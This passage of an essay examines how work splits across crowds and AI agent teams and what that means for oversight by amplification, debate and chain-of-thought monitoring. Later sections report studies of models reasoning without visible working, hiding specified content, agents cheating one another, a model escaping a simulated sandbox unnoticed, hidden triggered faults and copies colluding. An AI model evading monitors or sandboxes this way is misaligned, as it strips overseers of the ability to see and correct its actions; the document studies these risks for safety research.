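The pipelines were much faster than crowds but took far more work than a single prompt. The sorting pipeline never lost an item, while 84% of the single-prompt results left something out. Its categories were otherwise about as accurate as the single prompt's. Of 200 raters, 137 found the pipeline's stories more original, but 107 preferred the plots of the single-prompt stories. Overall, 112 preferred the pipeline's stories, a margin that could be due to chance.

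The general plans transferred from people to the model, but the sub-tasks often had to change. The original sorting workflow gave each person eight items at a time, but the model tried to find categories that covered several of them at once, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave it one at a time. The story pipeline kept suggesting vague changes, such as adding more detail. Asking for something new didn't help, so the researchers added checks that removed nearly half of the suggestions.

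People and models both left abrupt transitions in shortened texts, because they edited separate passages without seeing how the results would fit together. The plot problems arose because the model couldn't take in the whole story, so it worked from a summary and revised one scene at a time. Current models can easily take in a whole short story, so a designer today would not have to work this way.

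### One agent or several?

The strongest evidence on when to split work comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They ran 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compared one agent with four kinds of team:

- Independent agents work alone, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
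- Centralised teams have a coordinator that assigns sub-tasks and checks the results.
- Decentralised teams discuss the problem with each other over several rounds.
- Hybrid teams have a coordinator and also talk among themselves.

The table gives average success rates across the models.

| Task | One agent | Centralised team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1% |
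| Office tasks (WorkBench) | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1% |
| Crafting in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6% |

Averaged over all the tasks and teams, splitting made almost no difference, a relative change of −0.3%, but the effect varied by task, as the results for finance and Minecraft show. When a team analyses a merger, one agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. None of them needs the others' results to begin, and the coordinator combines the findings at the end. A single agent had to go through the same sources in turn and covered less.

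A single agent crafts a wall in Minecraft in three actions: it looks up the recipe, moves the stone onto the crafting grid and crafts the wall. A team of agents split the task, with one handling the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. The first two jobs were unnecessary, because looking up a recipe takes one step and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used up its budget on messages about the task.

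Kim, Gu and colleagues describe the budgets as matched, but the centralised teams probably used about three times as many tokens as single agents, since they succeeded about as often overall but had less than a third as many successes per token. The extra tokens make the teams' failures in Minecraft stronger evidence against them, but may also explain some of their gains in finance.

They also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This fits the prediction from crowdsourcing that splitting helps less as individual workers become more capable. The exact threshold isn't well supported, though, because the interaction behind it was no longer clearly significant once they accounted for having only six sets of tasks. Some results in the table also don't fit the threshold. One agent succeeded on 63% of the office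 tasks and the best team still did better, while teams gained little on web research even though one agent usually failed. How much the parts of a task depend on each other explains the difference between finance and Minecraft better than the threshold does.

Larger teams spent more of their effort on coordination. One agent took an average of 7 turns per task, a centralised team 28 and a hybrid team 44. Kim, Gu and colleagues predicted from these figures that ten agents would need about 157 turns. The prediction extrapolates from small teams, and a better way of organising the work might avoid some of the growth.

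*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern in app development. The tokens used per agent fell as the team grew, reached a minimum at about eight agents and then rose again. Eight may not be the best team size, because total token use kept rising with more agents, and a low figure per agent may just mean that each one had less to do. The later rise is more useful because it suggests that coordination was growing faster than any saving from sharing the work, as the crowdsourcing formula predicts.

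### Mistakes that later workers accept

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Cemri and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to sort the failures of agent teams into types. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it covers 1,642 recorded runs from seven systems and lists 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) describes some of these failures, in which agents carried on when they should have asked for clarification, withheld information, ignored what other agents had told them, or approved wrong answers.

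Most of these failures would be familiar to anyone who has run a crowd project. CrowdCode's workers also carried on with wrong data types because they couldn't request a correction. Cemri's group concluded that better models would not be enough and that agent systems need better organisation, a view *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes in support of its own design. But *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that an earlier version of Cemri's study tried clearer roles and better coordination, and found that these changes alone did not solve the problem.

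A list of failures cannot show whether splitting the task was a mistake. A single agent might have failed on the same tasks, and successful runs may contain just as many lapses. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit, since it examines only discussions that ended in a wrong answer. Identifying which lapses cause failure would require comparing these with successful discussions.

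Individual cases show how errors spread. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting chain that gave a confident probability based on almost no evidence. The later stages never checked whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence. Discussion between agents does not always correct errors either. In another case, agents criticised each other's forecasts and a correct minority view disappeared.

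Kim, Gu and colleagues found that a coordinator could help. Teams with a central coordinator failed to use an established fact in 8% of cases, compared with 24% for independent agents and 16% to 25% for a single agent, depending on the task. They also report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times in centralised teams. Those figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, while the rate of failed tasks rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

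A pipeline can also record the results of its checks incorrectly. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a proof search in which one agent wrongly reported that it had solved a problem. Three models then reviewed the proof. Two rejected it, and the third gave no verdict because of a technical error, which the system recorded as another rejection. The decision to reject the proof was right, but the same error with a correct proof could have been mistaken for a mathematical objection.

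### A large team proves a theorem

In December 2026, a team of agents at Google DeepMind proved a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from the 1980s about class groups. A class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails in a number system, and its elements can be added together. The agents proved that in the imaginary quadratic fields, a large family of number systems, the average number of elements *x* with 5*x* = 0 is exactly 2, counting zero. Mathematicians had settled the same question for 3*x* = 0 in 1971.

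The system, Cogentic, runs on an internal version of Gemini 4. 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how it divides the work. In each round, a coordinator splits the problem into several lines of attack, and separate agents try to prove the result along each. One group of reviewers then checks each draft for mistakes, while another compares the drafts for shared errors. The reviewers start by assuming every step is wrong. The system saves the sound parts of failed drafts, along with the dead ends, in a shared record for later rounds.

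Several of these features address problems that people had in Relay or crowdsourcing. The shared record keeps agents from repeating failed work, and the second group of reviewers looks for the kind of error that a majority vote would miss. The coordinator is not allowed to guess the answer or favour one approach, which should keep an early hunch from influencing everyone. Cogentic also wrote the main theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so the final proof did not depend on the reviewers being right.

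People designed this division of labour and chose the problem, but the agents found the decomposition. The agents replaced 5*x* = 0 with two conditions, 2*x* = *y* and 2*y* = −*x*. Together these give 4*x* = −*x*, and therefore 5*x* = 0, but this form is much closer to the solved case of 3*x* = 0.

The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the work, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026). After the agents showed that the average was finite, the research team pushed them to find its exact value. Pagano worked out the central idea only after the agents finished the proof, as 新智元 reports. He then turned it into a general method and gave it back to the agents, who used it to prove further results. People therefore set some of the goals and generalized the method, but did not supply the steps of the original proof.

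Cogentic has also worked with less help. In November, Google Research published six of Cogentic's papers in mathematics and computer science. According to 杨 (2026), in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论*, Cogentic started from the problem statements alone, with no mathematician involved. In one paper, it found the first known method for factoring whole numbers that uses no randomness and provably takes less than exponential time.

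These results show that groups of model workers can sometimes find their own way to split a hard problem. They are weaker evidence for factored cognition in Ought's sense, because Cogentic's agents know the whole problem and each can pursue a complete approach to it. The arrangement is closer to that of the flash organisations, whose workers also knew the project's goal.

It's also unclear how much the team of agents added, because DeepMind has not published a comparison with one agent given the same amount of computation. It has not published one for another of its systems either, which runs several lines of mathematical work in parallel. Tandemly's *The model scored 19%. The system scored 48%* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 19% of a set of very hard problems alone and 48% as part of this second system. The higher score may be due to the division of labour, the reviews or the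 larger number of attempts.

Larger teams can also introduce new problems. *Google descubre que su IA hace trampa al intentar resolver problemas matemáticos* (Miranda, 2026) describes a DeepMind study in which 100 agents working on maths problems learned to cheat one another. Agents with the same assignment don't necessarily cooperate, though Wei Dai expected copies to coordinate well because they would share a goal.

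### Fixed and changing plans

Cogentic's coordinator can divide the problem differently in each round. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026) describes another mathematical system whose coordinator can see the state of all the work and depart from its original plan. The crowd studies recommend this kind of flexibility, although neither system's success shows that a fixed plan would have failed.

The student replicas include a small example of how a fixed plan can go wrong. The original crowd workflow for writing news satire had eight sub-tasks, and workers chose which to use and in what order. Only one of the four students who rebuilt it noticed that the steps had no set order, and that student used just four. Others found that combining all eight overloaded the model. In one case, the instruction to be sarcastic took the humour out of the joke. Only one of the four versions beat a single prompt.

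A proper test of the prediction about fixed plans would give the same agents the same task with a fixed plan and with one they could revise, then change the goal halfway through. None of these studies did that, so this prediction has less support than the one about dependent parts.

### When one worker is enough

Splitting work across a pipeline can produce results about as good as a single worker's, or much worse. On SWE-bench Verified, the best team did about as well as one agent. In Minecraft, the same kinds of models succeeded much less often as a team than alone.

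EleutherAI's sums are a clearer case of a pipeline that has become unnecessary. Writing out the steps helped GPT-3 a great deal. A current model can do such sums without a special workflow, but the steps would still lead to the right answer. Someone who saw only that the pipeline no longer improved the score might wrongly conclude that the problem couldn't be split into steps.

A developer can tell these cases apart by making the job larger until a single agent begins to fail. Suppose a single agent and a team check ten contracts equally well, but only the team can check 1,000. Then splitting the smaller job was just unnecessary. But a Minecraft team that wastes its turns on a three-step recipe won't necessarily do better with a 30-step one, because every step still depends on the one before.

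## What do the human results imply for oversight by amplification?

Even if one agent does a job as well as a team, a developer may still want to split the job up, because small steps could be easier to check. Oversight by amplification depends on their being easier to check. A judge who can't assess a strong system's answer alone divides the assessment into sub-questions, delegates them and combines the replies. The judge has to be able to tell good answers from bad ones, and trustworthy enough that others can rely on its approval.

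A system can have one of these qualities without the other. Cogentic's agents were capable enough to prove a hard theorem, but mathematicians don't need to trust the agents to trust the proof, because Lean checked it. Ought's experiment with film reviews had the opposite result. Even with the most favourable settings, its judges rejected more than half of the true claims, though they accepted almost no false ones.

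How much this weakness matters depends on the judge's job. An overseer who had to approve every plan before an AI system acted on it would block most of the good plans. In training, the judge only has to reward true answers more often than false ones. At the rates in Ought's experiment, a system that always gave true answers would be rewarded about ten times as often as one that always gave false ones. But training also rewards any false answer the judge accepts. Ought's employees wrote only 25 false claims, whereas a model could try millions and learn to produce more like the one that was accepted.

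### Christiano's case for amplification

To train a system to do what a person wants, a developer needs some account of what that is, and a person's quick reaction is a poor guide on hard questions. In 2016 Christiano proposed HCH as the best precise account he knew of a person's "enlightened judgment", roughly what the person would conclude after thinking for far longer, though he said it had plenty of problems.

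Oversight by amplification is attractive because nobody has to write down the person's values as a formula. She answers one manageable question at a time, and amplification gives her enough help to judge a model slightly more capable than she is. Christiano hoped that the trained system would be as capable as the learning method behind it and still follow her judgement. He also saw a tension between these aims, because a more guarded person makes the system more likely to reflect her interests but less capable.

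Christiano considered both training a model to predict what the person would say and using reinforcement learning to find answers she would rate highly. In both cases, she could consult the system before responding. He guessed that reinforcement learning could probably keep its full capability under this arrangement, but that prediction probably could not. Reinforcement learning also depends more on the person's judgement, because it rewards the system for any answer she rates highly, including answers that only look good.

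Relay and Ought's trees tested what groups of cooperative people could do, so their failures are evidence against the capability of HCH but provide little evidence about its safety. Even the evidence about capability is weaker than it seems, because a round of amplification only has to beat one worker given a single turn, while a company wants a group to beat one person given the same total time. Ought expected its Relay problems to take one person at least 20 minutes, so a group of players with ten minutes each who solved four of them arguably met the standard for amplification, though only on a tenth of the problems they started.

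One commenter on Wentworth's essay argued that in later rounds, the person consults a model that has already learned from earlier rounds, rather than a stranger with ten minutes. A tree can therefore fail at important problems as long as the next round does better.

### Making unreliable workers reliable

Each round also adds opportunities for error. Suppose a worker gives an untrustworthy answer 1% of the time, and an amplified answer draws on ten workers and is untrustworthy if any of their answers is. Nearly 10% of amplified answers will then be untrustworthy. If a model learns to imitate these answers and the next round draws on ten copies of it, 63% of that round's answers will be untrustworthy.

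Christiano's proposed remedy, reliability amplification, uses redundancy to turn workers who are usually trustworthy into a group that almost always is. Let ε be the chance that a worker fails and *b* the number of workers behind an amplified answer. The amplified answer fails with a probability of about *b*ε. If three independent groups each produce an answer and the majority decides, the result fails with a probability of about

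3(*b*ε)².

This is smaller than ε only if ε is below 1/(3*b*²), which is one in 300 when *b* is ten. If workers fail once in 1,000 tries, amplification raises their failure rate to 1% and the vote lowers it to 0.03%, below the original 0.1%. If they fail 1% of the time, amplification raises the rate to 9.6% and the vote lowers it to 2.6%, which is still above 1%. A vote among five groups would lower it to about 0.75%, so a developer can make up for worse workers by using more of them.

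The calculation assumes that the groups fail independently, but copies of one model often fail on the same questions. Suppose one question in 10,000 makes every copy fail. After three rounds, the final answer depends on about 1,000 calls at the lowest level, so there is about a 10% chance that at least one of them involves such a question, and voting can't reduce that chance.

Failures that matter for safety may often be shared across copies of a model. A tired crowd worker presses the wrong button more or less at random, but a model that has learned to behave badly when it sees a certain phrase will do so in every copy that sees the phrase. The success of redundancy with crowds is therefore weak evidence that it would protect against a model with a hidden fault.

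### Three readings of HCH

William Saunders thought that people could be too confident about HCH because they had the wrong picture of the human in it. He described three possibilities:

- **Mechanical Turk.** Bob, a worker hired online, sees one question, thinks briefly, and either answers or asks other workers sub-questions.
- **Lookup table.** A safety research team led by Alice writes down 100 million questions that they claim capture all human reasoning. For each one, they also write the sub-questions to ask and simple code for combining the answers. The "human" is just a program that looks up the question.
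- **Overseer's manual.** Alice's team writes a manual on how to break questions down safely. Bob studies it and applies it while the team monitors his work.

Bob with the manual is a compressed version of the table. Nobody could write out a German translation of every possible ten-word English sentence, but a teacher can train someone to translate any of them.

People who picture amplification as Mechanical Turk argue that the whole tree should stay within human reasoning, and so be safe, because each worker means well, reasons as people do and writes in ordinary language that others can inspect. Saunders agreed that this might be safer than a computation with no people in it. But he would find it hard to trust such a tree as it grew, because it might hand control to an unsafe process, deliberately or by accident. For instance, a worker asked to find a better drug might suggest running a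 powerful search program that nobody understands, and each person could approve their own small part of that plan. People who picture Mechanical Turk overlook the design work in which someone could have anticipated this danger.

Alice's team does that design work, but a lookup table can deal only with what its designers prepared for. A commenter pointed out to Saunders that some people liked Christiano's approach because human good sense might cope with problems nobody had foreseen. Saunders replied that the designers could automatically add misspelled versions of every question, along with 1,000 questions that check an answer for sanity. Bob would understand a misspelled question without such help, but he can notice only so much if safety rules limit him to very short messages. Saunders accepted that human-like reasoning was not enough, and that HCH needed a larger argument for why the whole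 computation would be safe.

Ought moved away from the Mechanical Turk approach when it decided to have a few people work intensively on strategies, which is close to writing a manual. The million-move Tower of Hanoi run is even closer to a lookup table, since the researchers supplied the rule for every move. Results like these show that workers can follow a good procedure, so for open-ended questions the argument for safety depends on whether the designers have such a procedure.

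Good intentions can also keep a question from being answered. The alignment researcher Joe Collman argued that a judge who wants the best for the world may reward valuable information over an answer. The same reasoning applies to HCH. If someone asks which phone to buy, a worker who cares about the world might explain a promising cancer treatment instead.

### Persuasive errors

Wentworth imagined a similar failure, in which a worker far down the tree ignores his question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else, with an argument attached. If the argument is persuasive, the next worker passes the message on, whether or not it is true. A very large tree will produce many such messages, and even if nobody intends it, the ones that reach the top will be those that workers found hardest to drop.

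Suppose each worker asks ten sub-questions and the tree has seven levels below the top, so the lowest level has ten million workers. If one in a million of them sends up a false alarm, there will be ten alarms, and each has to get past the six people between its sender and the top. If half of the people who see an alarm pass it on, there is about a 15% chance that at least one reaches the top. If the alarms are persuasive enough that 95% of people pass them on, each has a 74% chance of reaching the top, and at least one almost certainly will.

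Wentworth also expected people's reflex to hide contrary evidence to make matters worse, because answers that omit that evidence are more persuasive and should spread further. Answers from workers who manage to blame their mistakes on somebody else's sub-question should also spread further.

Some evidence supports parts of this story. Ought's judges tended to believe the claims they read, and in one forecasting pipeline a confident probability passed through every stage with almost no support. Both cases involved a few steps rather than millions of workers.

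One commenter replied to Wentworth that HCH is especially vulnerable because its workers only talk to each other, and proposed putting them in a science laboratory, where they could test a good share of the sub-questions by experiment. In the example above, suppose each person who sees an alarm can run an independent test that exposes it half the time. All six people would then pass on the alarm only about 1% of the time, even if 95% of people would pass it on without the test.

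Wentworth said he would be a lot more optimistic if workers could run experiments, although he didn't think the lack of them was fatal. He thought copies of himself would spend much of their effort staying grounded and would watch for persuasive nonsense. He was much more pessimistic about most other people. He also distrusted his own confidence, since most people probably believe that a society of their copies would avoid the usual mistakes. Even when workers can run experiments, those who reflexively protect their answers may avoid the test most likely to prove them wrong.

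Developers can therefore sort tasks by whether answers can be tested in ways that don't depend on how persuasive they are. Programs and formal proofs have such tests, but career advice has very few, so a tree that gives it would be much more exposed to this problem.

### When the judge is a person

The crowdsourcing results are most relevant to oversight in which a person still makes the decision, because faster models don't make that person read faster or more skeptically.

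Debate is a related method of oversight in which two sides argue for competing answers and a judge chooses between them. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn’t Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested it with freelancers. Professional writers argued for the right and wrong answers to questions about short stories, and others wrote counter-arguments. The writers earned a larger bonus for persuading judges of a wrong answer. In one story, a machine that has captured some people mentions its "masters". One writer argued that the masters must be bounty hunters, who would want their captives unharmed, although the story mentions no bounty hunters.

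Sixteen judges, chosen for their accuracy in a trial, had up to five minutes for each judgement. They could look at the story and extracts from it, either with or without the arguments, and they could abstain. They were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time after the counter-arguments, compared with 74.8% and 17.5% without any arguments. The difference was not statistically significant, so the arguments had no clear effect.

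Changing the payments had a more visible effect. The judges had been more confident than expected, so Parrish and colleagues made abstaining the better choice for anyone less than 75% sure, up from 60%. Among judges who saw the arguments, wrong answers fell from 20.7% to 13.3%, but right answers also fell, from 72.2% to 64.7%. This trade may be worthwhile when a wrong approval is dangerous and the overseer can send doubtful cases elsewhere.

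Debate didn't help judges who could look up the story themselves, because the arguments had little to add. An overseer needs debate most when she can't check the source. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues tested this situation by showing judges only the passages of the story that debaters quoted. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% when a single expert argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Debate can therefore help people who depend on experts.

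Humans made the arguments in both experiments. A model could write thousands of versions of an argument and learn which ones persuade people, so a judge's record against freelancers may overstate how well she would do against a model. But she could also have a model search the source for her, which none of the judges in these experiments could do.

Whether a human judge should still make the final decision depends on how good the models are. One of Wentworth's commenters described a common sequence in machine learning in which people first do better than models, then people and models together do better than either alone, and eventually human input only makes the model's work worse. At that last stage, human judges would add errors on questions of fact, but they might still be needed on questions about what people want, as in Wentworth's example of the lawyer and the business owner.

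### Does splitting a question make reasoning more faithful?

Written reasoning helps an overseer only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. A model may choose an answer for one reason and write down another. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether decomposition reduces this problem, using 1,200 multiple-choice questions and an Anthropic model with the same base as Claude 1.3, which is now very old.

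One question was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model reasoned step by step in a single response. With factored decomposition, it first wrote sub-questions, such as when each band formed. It then answered them in separate calls that left out the original question, and used those answers in a last call to choose its final answer. In an intermediate method, the model wrote and answered the sub-questions in one response.

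Radhakrishnan and colleagues then planted a mistake in a reasoning step and had the model continue from there. If the final answer stayed the same, the model had probably not relied on that step. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer at the start. The model never mentioned the suggestion in the reasoning they looked at, so a drop in accuracy meant that something unstated had influenced it.

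| | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one response | Sub-questions in separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers changed by a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Answering the sub-questions in separate calls made the reasoning more faithful on both tests but the answers less accurate. Separate calls protected the model from the wrong suggestion because a call that has never seen the suggestion can't be swayed by it, while writing sub-questions in one response did not protect it. Some influence remained, since the calls that wrote the sub-questions and chose the final answer still saw the original question.

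Whether narrow context lowers accuracy also depends on the input. After a wrong suggestion, accuracy works out to about 73% for separate calls and 65% for chain of thought. Narrow context therefore raised accuracy by eight points when the input was misleading, though it lowered it by four when the input was clean. An overseer who expects someone to try to influence the answer might accept the four-point loss.

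The test with planted mistakes also shows a drawback of relying on written steps. A model that relies on them will go wrong when a step is wrong, as crowd workers did when they filled in a poor outline. With separate calls, the model sometimes wrote a sub-question that made no sense without the original, failed to get an answer, and asked it again in the same form. CrowdCode's workers had similarly been stuck with faulty descriptions.

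Radhakrishnan's group could not observe the model's actual reasoning, so these tests measure faithfulness only indirectly. The model's output in the final call might depend on every sub-answer and still not explain why one carried more weight than the others.

### Reasoning that nobody sees

Ought's ten-minute limit pushed participants to write down what they learned, because people can't think much in ten minutes. In 2026 it became clear that keeping a model call short doesn't ensure that the model writes down what it learned.

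The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

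One of these properties is a model's need to write out its working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. Models that AISI had tested before could solve only problems that would take about six minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty in mathematics, but six minutes fits within one of Ought's turns and 40 minutes would fill four. A model worker could do thinking that Ought would have wanted to split up, and leave no record except the answer.

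Models are also getting better at controlling what their written reasoning shows. In March 2026, OpenAI thought this ability was unlikely to pose a major risk yet, partly because it declined as models reasoned for longer. According to 凤凰网, AISI had found by December that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. These tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models do this unprompted.

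Both findings raise a concern for factored cognition, because short steps call for short reasoning, where omissions are easiest. *Monitoring Monitorability* also finds that longer written reasoning is typically easier to monitor. Splitting a job into many brief calls could therefore make each call harder to monitor, even while making the overall plan easier to follow. None of these studies tested decomposed work, so the size of this effect is unknown.

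The trend seems to come from ordinary progress. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without written steps when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately. Some architecture changes have the same effect, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can make models better at controlling what they write. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collects more evidence for the link with perplexity and asks every leading lab to publish its own figures. Developers want better text prediction for its own sake, so they are unlikely to give it up to keep reasoning visible.

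### What a small step still guarantees

An overseer who can't see all the reasoning inside a step can still control the step's inputs and outputs. Suppose a model would plant a weakness in payment software if it could. If it receives only a request for a function that tests whether a number is prime, it has no information about where the function will be used. It could sabotage every such function, but ordinary tests would soon expose it. This protection comes from the narrow context, and it works even if the model writes down none of its reasoning.

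This protection has limits. A model may guess the larger project from the wording of a sub-question, and whoever writes the sub-questions has to see more than everyone else. Copies of one model could also cooperate without exchanging messages, if each would independently let the same kind of flaw through. Pipelines that work well often give their workers plenty of context. Cogentic's agents, for example, know the whole problem, so Cogentic would have little of this protection.

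AISI's experiments on sandboxes, environments that limit what a model can do, suggest which actions an overseer can catch. The monitor saw only the model's actions. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest simulated sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts. The figure for earlier models was less than 15%. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions.

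Decomposition should therefore protect best against harm that takes many connected steps, since each worker controls only one of them. It should protect least when a single wrong answer is enough to cause harm, such as a false statement that a dangerous plan is safe.

Researchers can test this kind of oversight before any model is smarter than everyone. Ajeya Cotra proposed a method called sandwiching, in which people who lack expertise in a subject try to get expert-quality results from a model that has it. Experts then check the results. Wentworth expected such tests to go badly, for the same reason that a business owner working with a lawyer writes a worse contract than an owner who knows the law.

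Researchers could measure the value of decomposition by having some of the non-experts question one model that sees everything, while others use a tree of narrow calls with the same budget. In some runs, they would instruct the model to argue for a wrong answer without the non-experts knowing. They would then compare how many wrong answers each group approved and how many right ones it rejected. They should also repeat the test with models that can do more unwritten reasoning. The tree's advantage came from visible reasoning if it disappears with those models, and from isolating the calls if it remains.
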